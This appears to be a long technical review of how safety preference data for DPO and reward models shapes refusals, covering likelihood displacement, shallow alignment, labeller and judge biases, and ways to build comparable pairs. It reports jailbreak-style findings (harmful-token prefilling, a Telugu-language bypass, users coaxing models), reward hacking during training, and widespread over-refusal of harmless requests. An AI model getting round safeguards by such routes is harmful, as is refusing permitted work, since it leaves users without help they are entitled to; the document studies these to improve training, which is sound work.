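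Length affects the margin too, because a response's log-probability is a sum over its tokens. With β at 0.1, a margin of 4 requires the two log-ratios to differ by 40. A 400-token harmful answer can account for all of that 40 if each token becomes about 10 percent less likely. A short refusal that the model already gives one time in 20 can account for at most 3, even if its probability rises to 1. So when a short refusal is paired with a long harmful answer, DPO can reduce its loss mostly by making the harmful answer less likely, without making the refusal much more likely.

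### When the chosen response becomes less likely

DPO can reduce its loss while the chosen response becomes less likely, as long as the rejected one falls further. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement. The lost probability has to go to other responses, and the loss does not determine which ones.

In the first experiment, which used one-word answers, training OLMo-1B on a single prompt to prefer "No" to "Never" lowered the probability of "No" from 0.85 to as low as 0.01. "Yes" was among the words that became more likely. This happens because "No" and "Never" have similar representations, so the difference between them contains little of what they share, which is the refusal. Pushing the model along that difference can favour words unrelated to "No" or even opposite to it.

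They then tried to make two moderately safe chatbots, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, refuse more often. Each chatbot wrote two responses to every unsafe prompt in a test set called SORRY-Bench, and a judge model classified each response as a refusal or a non-refusal. Refusals ranked above non-refusals, and a reward model broke ties. For more than 70 percent of the prompts, both responses were refusals, so most training pairs ranked one refusal above another.

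After DPO on these pairs, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5 to 54.8 percent for Gemma and from 74.4 to 33.4 percent for Llama. The drops on held-out prompts were similar. The training had no helpfulness goal, so a trade-off between helpfulness and safety does not explain the drops. Breaking the ties at random gave similar results, which suggests that the way the reward model ranked refusals did not cause them either.

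Razin and colleagues could predict which pairs caused the drop. To compute their CHES score, they add up the model's internal vectors over the tokens of each response, take the inner product of the two sums, and subtract the squared length of the chosen response's sum. A high score means the model represents the two responses as similar. Training on only the 5 percent of pairs with the lowest scores, after an adjustment for length, prevented the drop and raised refusal rates. Adding a supervised term, which rewards the model directly for the chosen response, also prevented the drop but raised refusal rates less.

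This creates a conflict for anyone trying to remove a quality gap. A pair of refusals, one considerate and one curt, is very useful in a reward model's data because it helps to identify b. In DPO data, the same pair could make the model comply with dangerous requests, because DPO changes the probability of producing text, whereas a reward model only scores it. Developers who want to teach better refusals through DPO should therefore track the log-probability of the chosen responses, and probably add a supervised term.

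Pairs with one refusal and one compliant answer usually had lower scores in this experiment, so a typical safety pair should be less risky. But in general-purpose data, pairs with high unadjusted scores often had a longer rejected response, as is also the case when a curt refusal is preferred to a long harmful guide.

DPO also worked without displacement on human-labelled responses from many different models. Using many models makes the responses more distinct, but it can also introduce the style differences that a developer is trying to remove. Ideally, the responses in each pair should differ clearly in content but share a style.

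*A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* points out that a margin-based loss sets no target for either response by itself, so training may also raise the probability of an unsafe rejected response, provided that the probability of the chosen response rises faster.

### Why the opening words matter so much

The style cues in a safety pair are often concentrated at the start of the response, where a refusal apologises and a harmful answer agrees to help. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that safety training has most of its effect there too. They compared safety-trained chatbots with their base models, token by token, on harmful answers. The KL divergence between the models' predictions, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, was high for the first few tokens and much lower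 afterwards.

They also showed that a base model can look safe if its responses start with a few words of refusal. Llama-2-7B without safety training gave harmful responses to 68.6 percent of the harmful requests in their benchmark. When they forced its responses to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1 percent. For Gemma-7B, it fell from 85.4 to 1.0 percent. Models learn from ordinary text that a refusal usually continues as a refusal, so safety training can succeed on normal tests just by making those first words more likely.

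The reverse also holds. When the researchers supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the safety-trained Llama-2 chatbot continued harmfully in 42.1 percent of cases. They then fine-tuned it on 256 safety examples. Half the time, the training response began with up to 100 harmful tokens and then switched abruptly to a refusal. This fine-tuning reduced the rate of harmful continuations to 2.8 percent. Although the abrupt switch makes the training text incoherent, the model's win rate on ordinary instructions fell only from 51.8 to 49.5 percent.

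Later work offers two explanations for the pattern. *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?* (Young, 2026) proves that the training signal at a token depends on how much the choice of that token changes the expected harm of the whole response. Once the opening has determined whether the response is a refusal, later tokens no longer change the expected harm, so the signal there is zero. On this account, more data or better optimisation would not extend the effect of training to later tokens, because changing only the early ones is already optimal for the objective. The proof assumes that harm is known and fixed, and it does not establish how early harm is determined in real responses, which is an empirical question.

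*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai et al., 2026) gives a different reason why later tokens receive a weaker training signal than the first ones, and it applies to both supervised fine-tuning and DPO. After the first few words of a refusal, the base model already predicts the rest with confidence, so training has little left to correct. The paper's proof assumes that this confidence approaches certainty. In its measurements on two Llama models, however, the probability of the next token rose sharply after the opening but levelled off at around 0.5, so the signal on later tokens should be weaker but not negligible.

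*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) attributes the pattern to training on sequences in general, since early tokens influence the prediction of every later one. Results from ordinary preference data fit this broader view. In *Shallow Preference Signals* (2025), Qi, Qiu and colleagues cut every response short before training reward models on the pairs. With one dataset, a model trained on the first 40 percent of each response reached 76.35 percent accuracy on a standard test, compared with 75.85 percent for full responses and 69.92 percent for the first quarter. With another dataset, training on the first half of each response instead of the whole raised accuracy from 65.96 to 72.16 percent.

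Together these findings suggest that a style gap in the first sentence does more damage than one much later in the response. The derivation of Young's formula works for any fixed score of the whole response, including the two-feature reward. A response's opening words may settle its safety, while every later sentence still affects its quality. Most of the signal late in a response would then come from b. If b is negative because the reward model learned from curt refusals, that signal favours stopping early or writing badly. This is only an inference from the mathematics, but a reward model that penalises good writing could also worsen safe answers that are not refusals.

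Some newer methods do change later tokens. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026), which trains models to reason about safety before answering, reports a KL divergence that stays high throughout responses to safety prompts and low on general ones. But Young shows that, because all positions share the same weights, ordinary training can also alter late tokens without making the model better at recovering from a harmful start, so a high KL divergence late in a response doesn't by itself show better recovery. A more direct test is to supply part of a harmful answer and count how often the model returns to a safe response.

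### Suan and the pairs that are already right

The gradient weight may also help explain over-refusal. Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026), in *Suan*, argue that DPO keeps training on pairs that the model already ranks correctly, and that this extra training makes the model refuse harmless requests. DPO's weight depends on how far the model has moved from its frozen copy, not on which response the model is more likely to give. A pair therefore starts with a weight of 0.5 even if the model was already far more likely to give the refusal than the harmful answer before training. The weight then falls slowly because β is small.

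Their method, also called Suan, changes the weight and adds a separate restraint. The loss has two parts:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Suan}} = -\log \sigma\left(\log \frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi(y^- \mid x)} + \tau\right) + \beta \sum_{y \in \{y^+,\, y^-\}} \log \cosh\left(\tfrac{1}{2} \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)$$

The first part compares the model's own probabilities, without the frozen copy. With τ set to 1, a pair whose responses are equally likely gets a gradient weight of 0.27. If the log-probability of the refusal is already 5 higher than that of the other response, the weight is about 0.002. The second part pulls the probabilities of both responses back towards their original values, which limits likelihood displacement. This pull is capped, so it cannot dominate training.

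Cherednichenko and Klypa tested the method on eight open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. They first taught each model to follow instructions, then trained it on safety pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF. They compared Suan with DPO and with two of its variants, one of which, IPO, aims for a fixed margin where DPO always gains from a larger one. These are averages over the eight models:

| Training | Harmless requests refused, OR-Bench | Harmless requests refused, XSTest | Harmful requests answered unsafely, HarmBench | Answer quality, AlpacaEval (1 to 5) |
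|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | 1.9% | 4.2% | 39.6% | 4.3 |
| DPO | 31.7% | 25.3% | 4.8% | 3.9 |
| IPO | 4.0% | 7.1% | 26.3% | 4.3 |
| Suan | 4.0% | 7.4% | 11.6% | 4.4 |

Suan almost eliminated the over-refusal that DPO caused on OR-Bench and kept the quality of ordinary answers. But it was less safe than DPO, on average, on all four safety benchmarks in the study, so the paper's claim of "superior safety alignment" holds only if over-refusal and answer quality count too. The comparison with IPO is more impressive because the two methods refused about as many harmless requests, but Suan gave fewer than half as many unsafe answers. Its advantage over IPO therefore does not come simply from training less.

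The evidence for the proposed cause is less direct because Suan changes the weight and the restraint together. On Llama-3.1, Suan still beat DPO on over-refusal when β was very small, which suggests that the weight is the cause. However, Cherednichenko and Klypa chose Suan's settings using some of the same benchmarks and ran the other methods with their published defaults.

The new weight also depends on length. A short refusal is usually far more probable than any particular page-long guide because it has fewer tokens. Suan would therefore count such a pair as already correct and give it a weight near 0 from the first step, while a long, considerate refusal paired with a short harmful answer would get a weight close to 1. Some of the improvement may come from giving little weight to curt refusals. Running Suan on both length-matched and unmatched pairs would show how much.

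### What the two-feature model leaves out

The two-feature model with a and b gives quality the same weight for every request, so it has to fit both helpfulness pairs and clumsy refusals with one weight. Real reward models also take the request as input, so they can learn to reward different things in different contexts. A reward model might learn a quality weight of +2 for ordinary questions from helpfulness pairs, and a weight of −2 for risky-looking questions from clumsy refusals. It would then reward good writing on almost all requests, and terseness only on those that mention drugs, weapons or spying, including harmless ones.

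One of the models in the Suan experiments behaved a little like this. After DPO, Qwen-3's refusals of harmless but risky-sounding requests on OR-Bench rose from 1.7 to 34.6 percent, while its quality score on AlpacaEval's ordinary instructions barely changed, from 4.31 to 4.28. Its scores on two other quality tests fell somewhat more, and most of the other models got clearly worse on ordinary instructions. Refusing is also different from writing badly. Damage can be concentrated on risky-looking requests, but we can't conclude from these results that a quality gap caused it.

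A reward model trained on helpfulness pairs about recipes and spreadsheets can learn how much quality matters for those requests, but may not learn how much it matters for a question about medication doses. To teach that, the dataset needs pairs of safe answers that differ in quality, written for requests that look risky. Tests need such pairs too, because a reward model can pass every check on ordinary prompts and still prefer the worse of two safe answers to a sensitive question.

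Reward models can also combine safety and quality in ways that a sum cannot express. Good writing makes a refusal better, but it may make a harmful guide worse, because clear instructions are easier to follow. A reward model that had learned this would reward quality in safe answers and penalise it in harmful ones. It could still rank clumsy refusals above fluent harmful answers. But training only on such pairs would not require it to learn this distinction, because penalising good writing in all answers fits them just as well.

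## Choosing who labels the pairs

The quality gap affects how labellers judge a pair, before any model is trained on it. Someone comparing a curt refusal with a fluent guide to reading a girlfriend's messages may pick the guide because it is useful, or the refusal because it looks responsible, without thinking much about the harm in either case. Developers can get labels from ordinary users, trained annotators, LLM judges (language models that compare or grade responses) or existing reward models. Users tend to err towards the guide, and LLM judges towards the refusal. Trained annotators' errors depend largely on their instructions, and existing reward models disagree too much to err in a common direction.

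### What users vote for

Much of the evidence about users comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer or declare a tie. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, analysed 49,938 of these comparisons. Pasch used 3,500 hand-labelled answers to train and test a classifier based on the language model RoBERTa. The classifier was right for 88 percent of the answers held out for testing, and it then labelled the whole dataset. It separates refusals from disclaimers, which add a caveat but still attempt the task. It also separates ethical reasons, such as safety or legality, from technical ones, such as having no access to live data.

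| Type of answer | Share of answers | Won | Lost | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard answer | 87.2% | 36% | 33% | 31% |
| Ethical disclaimer | 1.2% | 38% | 34% | 28% |
| Technical disclaimer | 5.7% | 30% | 39% | 31% |
| Technical refusal | 3.2% | 16% | 46% | 39% |
| Ethical refusal | 2.7% | 8% | 51% | 41% |

When users compared refusals with standard answers, ethical refusals won only 4 percent of the time and technical refusals 13 percent. Refusals tend to be short, but length did not fully explain these losses. In a regression that controlled for length, similarity to the question and the models involved, an ethical refusal was still about 37 percentage points less likely to win than a standard answer, and a technical refusal 21 points less likely.

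Both kinds of refusal withhold what the user asked for, so the missing help is not the whole explanation either. Pasch suggests that ethical refusals can come across as moralising or judging the user's motives. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a study of 3,200 responses, found that most models justify their refusals on ethical grounds and so shift the blame onto the user.

An ethical refusal's chance of winning rose by 9 percentage points for each standard deviation of extra length, and by 1.6 points for each standard deviation of similarity to the user's question. Ethical refusals won 11 percent of the time when OpenAI's moderation tool flagged the request, and 7 percent when it did not. Even when the tool flagged a request for illegal activity, users preferred the ethical refusal only 15 percent of the time and the other answer 34 percent.

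About 70 percent of the ethical refusals answered unflagged requests, including light-hearted jokes and questions about cheating in video games. Users had good reason to vote against many of these refusals. The overall penalty therefore reflects both fair complaints about over-refusal and a failure to reward refusals of dangerous requests, and a developer would want to learn only from the complaints.

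Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *EVALTREE*, found the same failure while testing a tool for locating models' weaknesses. The tool sorts a benchmark's questions into a tree of topics and ranks the models on each branch. On a branch about communication in sensitive contexts, the small models Zephyr-7B and Alpaca 13B ranked well above GPT-4 and Claude 2.1. This branch contained many toxic requests, and voters tended to prefer the models that complied.

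The researchers looked at every comparison in which a moderation tool flagged only one of the two answers as toxic. The toxic answer won 50.89 percent of the time and won or tied 71.98 percent of the time. On the sensitive branch, the figures were 86.84 and 97.37 percent. These match 33 and 37 out of 38, so that sample may contain only 38 comparisons. An answer can also be toxic because it is crude or insulting, even if it contains no dangerous instructions.

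A broader study, *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025), found this dislike of refusals without looking for it. The study searched seven datasets for features that predict people's choices, using sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal representation of a text into simpler features that people can interpret. It reports that users of LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena) tend to vote against refusals, often in favour of toxic content.

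The dislike may depend on the labelling task. Arena voters bring their own requests and usually want them fulfilled, while the workers on the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF were looking for harm.

An average over a whole dataset can make this dislike look negligible. *Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) measured how closely various traits go with winning in 10,000 Arena conversations. Its strength score, which runs from −1 to 1, is the agreement between votes and trait, corrected for chance, multiplied by the share of pairs in which one answer shows the trait more than the other. Structured formatting scored 0.17 and verbosity 0.16, while refusing scored only −0.05.

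But refusals are rare, so the score stays close to zero however much users dislike them. If exactly one answer was a refusal in a tenth of the pairs, a score of −0.05 would mean that the refusal won only a quarter of those votes.

### Why user preference cannot define safety

Arena votes do not record why someone asked a question. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) set the motive by giving 480 people roles to play. Each participant had eight exchanges with a chatbot, four with a harmless motive and four with a malicious one, for 3,840 evaluations in total. One question was how to recover deleted messages from a phone. In the harmless role, the participant was helping a relative who had lost family messages and photos, and in the malicious role, they wanted to expose someone else's private conversations.

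GPT-4o had written five responses to each question. They were a direct refusal, a refusal with an explanation, a redirection to a safer topic, partial compliance and full compliance. Participants rated the response they saw on seven-point scales. The table gives the average difference from full compliance, in points:

| Response | Helpfulness | Satisfaction | Ethical appropriateness | Frustration |
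|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial compliance | −1.42 | −1.41 | −0.62 | +1.11 |
| Redirection | −2.79 | −2.74 | −1.71 | +2.27 |
| Refusal with explanation | −3.08 | −2.68 | −1.45 | +2.31 |
| Direct refusal | −3.68 | −3.45 | −2.36 | +2.85 |

Zheng and colleagues count partial compliance as a refusal strategy, and it was by far the least disliked of the four. They recommend it to designers, but the version they tested was a deliberately vague answer that looked cooperative, with no mention that anything was left out. When participants rated how far each response did what they asked, it scored only 1.34 points below full compliance, compared with 4.18 points below for a direct refusal. Participants may have disliked it less partly because many of them did not notice the refusal. Anthropic's constitution for its models rules out this kind of hidden withholding. An answer that gives general information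 and is open about what it leaves out might do less well, but the study did not test one.

Participants preferred full compliance in the malicious roles too, and they reacted worse to refusals in those roles than in the others. The role's motive explained almost none of the variation in how ethically appropriate they found a response. This is a basic problem with using satisfaction to measure safety. Someone who wants to expose another person's private messages would be satisfied by an answer that explains how, and the person whose messages they are doesn't rate the answer.

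The study is weaker evidence about fluent harmful answers, because the questions sounded innocent and the researchers screened every response to make sure it was harmless. Participants were also acting, and nobody could check how seriously they took their roles. The results show that a bad motive did not put people off a harmless answer. The Arena votes are better evidence of what people choose when one answer is toxic.

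### The evidence from chat logs

Some evidence suggests that refusals matter much less to users in ordinary conversation. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) searched two large chat logs, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, for feedback in users' follow-up messages, such as thanks, corrections or a rephrased request. From each log they sampled 1,000 turns that drew positive feedback, 1,000 that drew negative feedback and 1,000 at random, then counted the refusals among the model's responses.

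Refusals made up about 2.5 percent of responses in LMSYS and less than 1 percent in WildChat, and the rate was about the same whether the feedback was positive or negative. Liu and colleagues conclude that users mostly complain about unsatisfactory answers, not refusals. A developer who wants to know why users are unhappy in general should probably look at other causes before refusals.

This does not make users reliable judges of safety pairs, where refusals are common by design. On fully annotated conversations, the automatic labels for positive, negative and no feedback matched the human labels only 55 percent of the time, which would make any difference between the groups harder to see. The method also misses users who give up after a refusal, because they leave no feedback.

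Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, estimated how a refusal affects whether the user sends another message. Chatbots generate their words partly at random, so the same model sometimes refuses a risky request and sometimes answers a nearly identical one, and Kireyev compared such cases. The estimates were precise for 13 combinations of model and chat log. In seven of them, a refusal made users 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to continue, with the largest drop for the original GPT-4. The other six showed no clear effect. One of those had a positive estimate, which Kireyev attributes to persistent users retrying the request, so users who continue are not always satisfied.

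The requests that drew positive feedback were slightly more toxic than average in both logs. When Liu and colleagues read examples, they found users praising models for not refusing inappropriate requests. Some LMSYS users praised a model to encourage it to go further with a harmful task. A developer who treated all praise as a sign of a good response would therefore collect some labels from people trying to bypass the model's safety training.

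### Trained annotators

Trained annotators can apply a policy that users have never read, and they have no personal interest in getting the answer, but style still affects their judgements. Findeis and colleagues compared labels for 10,000 conversations in the MultiPref dataset, where two experts, two non-experts and GPT-4 Turbo had judged every pair. All of them favoured longer answers, with strength scores for verbosity of 0.30 and 0.32 in the two sets of expert labels, 0.37 in both sets of non-expert labels and 0.38 for GPT-4 Turbo. The scores for structured formatting followed the same order, at 0.22 and 0.23 for experts, 0.25 and 0.26 for non-experts and 0.29 for GPT-4 Turbo.

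Expertise thus seems to reduce the influence of style without removing it. The longer answers may also have been better, which would justify some of this preference. Refusing was not among the five traits on which the groups differed most, so their scores for it differed by no more than 0.06. But because refusals are rare, a small difference in this score could still hide a large difference in how people vote.

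Instructions probably matter more than expertise. For its early harmlessness data, Anthropic told crowdworkers to pick the more harmful of two replies and counted the other as preferred, which favoured evasive replies. If asked to pick the more helpful reply, the same people would often have chosen the harmful one. Crowdworkers have an advantage over users as labellers because a developer can change their instructions but can't control what Arena voters want.

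### LLM judges and reward models

LLM judges are cheap and fast, and their reputation rests partly on *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023). It found that strong models agreed with human preferences more than 80 percent of the time, about as often as human experts agreed with one another. But it tested the judges on general chatbot quality, with human preference as the standard. In a safety pair, users often prefer the unsafe response, so a judge that matched their preferences perfectly would often choose it too.

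In a second paper, from May 2025, Pasch found that LLM judges rate ethical refusals more favourably than users do. This may be an improvement for dangerous requests, since users penalise refusals that a safety policy requires, but for harmless requests it means the judge overrates unnecessary refusals. Most of the ethical refusals in Pasch's first study were replies to unflagged requests, so a judge that favoured all of them equally would reward a lot of over-refusal.

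A judge can also mistake signs of caution, such as an apology or a note about ethics, for safety. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) describes a request for ways to launch a deepfake advertisement using a brand's spokesperson without permission. Two models refused the request in English but answered it in full when it was in Telugu. Both answers were in English, and one gave a step-by-step procedure with a short section on ethics at the end. The LLM judge accepted this answer because of that section. This is a single example, but it shows that a judge inclined towards cautious language will not always favour the refusal.

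Existing reward models are even cheaper but less predictable. Zheng and colleagues scored the five types of response with five widely used reward models and with GPT-4o as a judge. Partial compliance often scored lowest among the refusal strategies, although users disliked it least. When the prompt stated a malicious motive, several models gave their highest score to a direct refusal, which users disliked most. On requests that sounded harmful, two of the reward models ranked full compliance first regardless of the motive. A developer could therefore get opposite labels for the same pair by choosing a different reward model.

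The low scores for partial compliance may help explain why chatbots rarely use it. Zheng and colleagues tested nine language models and found it less often than other kinds of refusal, but they did not trace any chatbot's training to these reward models. They also report that most reward models favoured full and partial compliance on innocent-sounding questions with a harmless motive, so partial compliance does not always score low.

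When a reward model labels new pairs, the model trained on them also learns how the reward model weighs safety against quality. If the reward model gives too much weight to good writing, the new model will too, and collecting more labels from the same reward model will not average out the error.

### Separate questions and where to check the answers

Labellers who answer only one question, such as which response is better, must each decide how much the harm should count. If they answer separate questions about safety and quality, the developer can make that decision by setting a fixed rule for combining the answers. Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE* describes a large study with a similar design. People talk to two anonymous models, compare them on task performance, communication style, fluidity, and trust and ethics, and then pick an overall winner.

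Questions about helpfulness and ethics also have to be worded so that they don't overlap. Zheng and colleagues asked about the two separately, but in the ethics question they told participants to consider how well the response "balanced being helpful with avoiding potential harms". An unhelpful response could then lose points on both questions, which may be one reason full compliance scored highest for ethical appropriateness.

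Under a better safety instruction, labellers would judge how much the response could help someone cause a harm that the policy covers. They would ignore tone and length, and give no credit for an apology or a warning. Under the quality instruction, they would judge how clear, fluent and considerate the response is, without marking it down for leaving out what the policy forbids. The deepfake answer would then get no safety credit for its ethics section.

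Labellers also need rules for borderline cases, which are hard to foresee. Pasch labelled a first batch to find the ambiguous answers, then refined the rules over several rounds. Under one rule, a response that declines and offers a legal alternative still counts as a refusal. Under another, a response that gives both ethical and technical reasons counts as ethical. GPT-4 Turbo's labels, which used the same categories, agreed only moderately well with the human labels (0.67, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Pasch reviewed a sample of 50 disagreements and judged the human label correct in 49, but a reviewer who had no part in the labelling would have been more impartial.

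Agreement between judges can vary widely from one question to the next. In *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (2026), three LLM judges checked translations and summaries of sensitive legal material. Their agreement was about 0.98 on whether a model had refused and 0.75 to 0.80 on whether it had added a disclaimer. They agreed only roughly on quality, so the researchers dropped that measure. A developer who checked agreement on refusals alone would have missed the weaker agreement on the other questions. Even near-perfect agreement does not prove that judges are right, since three models can share the same bias.

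The most informative pairs are those in which safety and quality conflict. Suppose the safer response is better written in 900 of 1,000 pairs and worse written in the other 100. A judge that ignored safety and always chose the better-written response would still appear excellent, with 90 percent accuracy at picking the safer response, despite being wrong on all 100 pairs where safety and quality conflict.

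Developers should therefore have trained annotators carefully label a set of conflicting pairs, and separately report each judge's agreement with their labels on those pairs. A few hundred pairs would be better than 100, because with 100 a measured agreement of 85 percent is uncertain by about 7 points either way. These pairs expose a judge that leans towards the guide. Developers should also include harmless requests, each with a polite refusal and a plainly written useful answer, to detect a judge that leans towards refusals.

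If a judge fails on only one kind of pair, developers can keep its other labels and send that kind to trained annotators. Movva and colleagues did something similar with Arena data, relabelling only the harmful examples and keeping the other votes. This improved safety by 37 percent without reducing general performance.

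## Writing and selecting pairs of comparable quality

If every safe response in a dataset is a curt refusal and every harmful one is a fluent guide, the developer has to change the responses, because the labels are already right. The four main ways to do this are to rewrite the safe response, have the model being trained write both responses, keep only pairs with similar quality scores, or add pairs in which safety and good writing do not go together.

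Rewriting gives the most control over the wording. Having one model write both responses removes the differences between two writers, and filtering needs no new text. But a model can't learn anything about quality from a pair of equal quality. It can learn that a considerate refusal is better than a curt one only from added pairs that compare the two.

### When the model writes both responses

In *More is Less*, Wang and colleagues compared seven ways of making safety pairs. They fine-tuned six models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, on 100,000 examples each, half of them from PKU-SafeRLHF. They then ran DPO on pairs made for the same 10,000 PKU-SafeRLHF prompts. To test safety, they gave each trained model 100 harmful requests from the AdvBench benchmark, and GPT-4o scored the answers for harm from 1 to 5. The attack success rate is the share of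 answers that scored 5.

| Chosen response | Rejected response | Attack success, Llama-3.1-8B | Average over six models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own, scored best by a reward model | Model's own, scored worst | 16% | 14% |
| Best from a pool of 11 models | Worst from the same pool | 30% | 22% |
| Preferred by human labellers | Not preferred by them | 27% | 26% |
| Best from a pool of six similar-sized models | Worst from the same pool | 26% | 28% |
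| GPT-4o's | Model's own | 56% | 54% |
| A larger model's | Model's own | 50% | 55% |
| Preferred by human labellers | Model's own | 64% | 57% |

Self-generated pairs gave the lowest rate for all six models, though sometimes by only two or three points. The choice of method hardly affected general ability. When the researchers made pairs from general prompts instead, Llama-3.1-8B averaged between 56 and 58 percent on five benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning with every method. Those benchmarks don't measure writing quality, so they would not show whether the answers had become curt or vague.

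When GPT-4o wrote the chosen responses, the training loss fell to nearly zero within the first few steps and stayed there. With self-generated pairs, it fell slowly and remained fairly high. Wang and colleagues interpret the sudden drop as reward hacking, meaning that the model lowered the loss through a shortcut without becoming safer. GPT-4o's style would be such a shortcut. Once the loss is that low, DPO's gradient is almost zero, so the model can learn little more from the pairs.

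Wang and colleagues also trained a linear classifier to tell chosen responses from rejected ones. With GPT-4o's responses as chosen, its scores clustered near 1 for chosen and 0 for rejected, with almost no overlap. With self-generated pairs, the scores overlapped much more. Across all the models and datasets, attack success was lowest when the classifier did moderately well. They call this a "sweet spot" and argue that the model learns superficial patterns when the responses are too easy to separate, and gets a weak or contradictory safety signal when they are too hard to separate.

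This is a reasonable hypothesis, but no experiment changed separability alone, because the datasets also differed in who wrote the responses and how they were labeled. High separability can also have a good cause, since a classifier that reads whole responses may be detecting the difference between refusing and helping. A style-only classifier, as in a dataset audit, is a better test for shortcuts.

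### Why matching length and format barely helped

Wang and colleagues then tried to remove some obvious differences. They used pairs made up of the human-preferred response and the model's own response. These pairs had already given an attack success rate of 51 percent, the same as in the main results for Llama-2-7B.

| Change to the pairs | Attack success |
|---|---|
| None | 51% |
| Equal average length for chosen and rejected responses | 49% |
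| Stray markers and list symbols removed | 60% |
| Only pairs with equal relevance scores from GPT-4 | 53% |

With 100 test prompts, each rate is uncertain by about 10 points either way, so any of these changes could be due to chance. But self-generated pairs lowered Llama-2-7B's rate to 10 percent, a difference too large to be due to chance. Length, format and relevance, taken one at a time, therefore seem to explain little of that difference. The length control was also fairly weak, because the two responses in a pair can still differ greatly in length when the averages are equal.

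The labels may explain more. The three worst methods automatically labeled the outside response as chosen and the model's own as rejected, without anyone comparing the two, even if the model had refused well. When the outside response was the human-preferred one from PKU-SafeRLHF, it may often have been harmful, since Kumar and colleagues judged most of the chosen responses in that dataset unsafe. Some of these pairs probably trained the model to prefer a harmful answer to its own safe one.

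Training on responses from the pool of 11 models, which included GPT-4o and four larger models, gave an average attack success rate of 22 percent, compared with 54 to 57 percent for the three worst methods. A reward model had compared the responses in that pool. Switching to the model's own responses lowered the average by only another 8 points. Unchecked labels may therefore have done more damage than responses written by other models, but the methods also differ in other ways, so these comparisons don't isolate either effect.

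All of these results also depend on a single judge, GPT-4o, whose scores were sometimes odd. One test prompt asked for a script to exploit software vulnerabilities. Three differently trained versions of Llama-2-7B described what such a script would do without writing any code, and GPT-4o gave all three the maximum harm score. The safety results also leave out the models' scores before DPO, so it is unclear whether the worst pairs made the models less safe or just failed to make them safer.

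### The model's own responses or someone else's

*Index SLM Technical Report* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), on a small chatbot at the Chinese video company Bilibili, describes a cleaner comparison. The rejected response was always the model's ordinary answer, and the chosen response was always a refusal. People wrote the refusals in one version, while in the other the model wrote them after a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) led it to refuse.

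The human-written refusals had high perplexity, meaning the model assigned their wording low probability. Training on them made the model refuse too often and lose other skills. Training on its own refusals taught it to decline unsafe requests without these side effects, so the developers used those instead. They give no numbers for this comparison, but it is consistent with the idea that training on unfamiliar text changes a model more.

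Research on reasoning models, which write out their thinking before answering, suggests the same. *ThinkSafe* (2026) has the model write its own refusals, filters them with a safety classifier, and argues that such data preserve the model's abilities better than a teacher model's responses do. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) says that responses from other sources can provide strong supervision but may shift the model away from its usual way of writing.

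Self-generated pairs have limits. A model that can only write curt refusals will produce curt chosen responses. A model that already refuses most requests will mostly produce pairs of two refusals. Self-generated pairs of this kind made Razin and colleagues' chatbots refuse less often.

That doesn't necessarily contradict Wang and colleagues' results, because the models in *More is Less* had been through only a first round of fine-tuning and their responses probably varied more in safety. Before training, a developer should count how many self-generated pairs contain one safe and one unsafe response. If every sample for a prompt is a refusal, drawing more samples may help.

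*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) proposes a compromise for supervised fine-tuning, in which the model rewrites a safety response from another source, including its reasoning. Two filters then remove bad rewrites, such as those with reasoning that never finishes or those that comment on the rewriting instructions instead of answering. The rewrite can keep the substance of a better writer's refusal in wording typical of the model. This approach might also work for the chosen side of a preference pair.

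*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) defines on-policy data as pairs written by the model being trained or a recent version of it. Producing these pairs throughout training is expensive because it requires a judge at every stage. Generating one batch beforehand and mixing it with existing pairs is cheaper. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization-based LM* (2025) found that the kind of data a model needs changes as alignment progresses, so self-generated pairs may not always be best.

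### Rewriting the refusal

*Refuse without Refusal* is the most detailed test of what happens when only the safe response changes. Kim and Kim kept the same 256 harmful requests and had Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct edit the refusals, preserving the original wording where possible. They then fine-tuned several base models on these examples mixed with 1,024 ordinary instructions. The table shows how Llama-3.1-8B behaved after training on each version. XSTest contains harmless questions that sound dangerous, while the other two benchmarks contain harmful requests.

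| Refusals in the training data | Harmless XSTest questions answered | Complied, AdvBench | Complied, MaliciousInstruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock statement, then reason | 39% | 2% | 2% |
| "Thank you for asking!", then reason | 44% | 2% | 4% |
| Stock statement only | 48% | 3% | 2% |
| One of 15 varied statements, then reason | 55% | 2% | 2% |
| Reason only, in generic terms | 66% | 3% | 2% |
| Reason only | 71% | 2% | 6% |
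| First sentence of the reason only | 74% | 2% | 5% |
| Reason only, naming the specific request | 80% | 4% | 5% |

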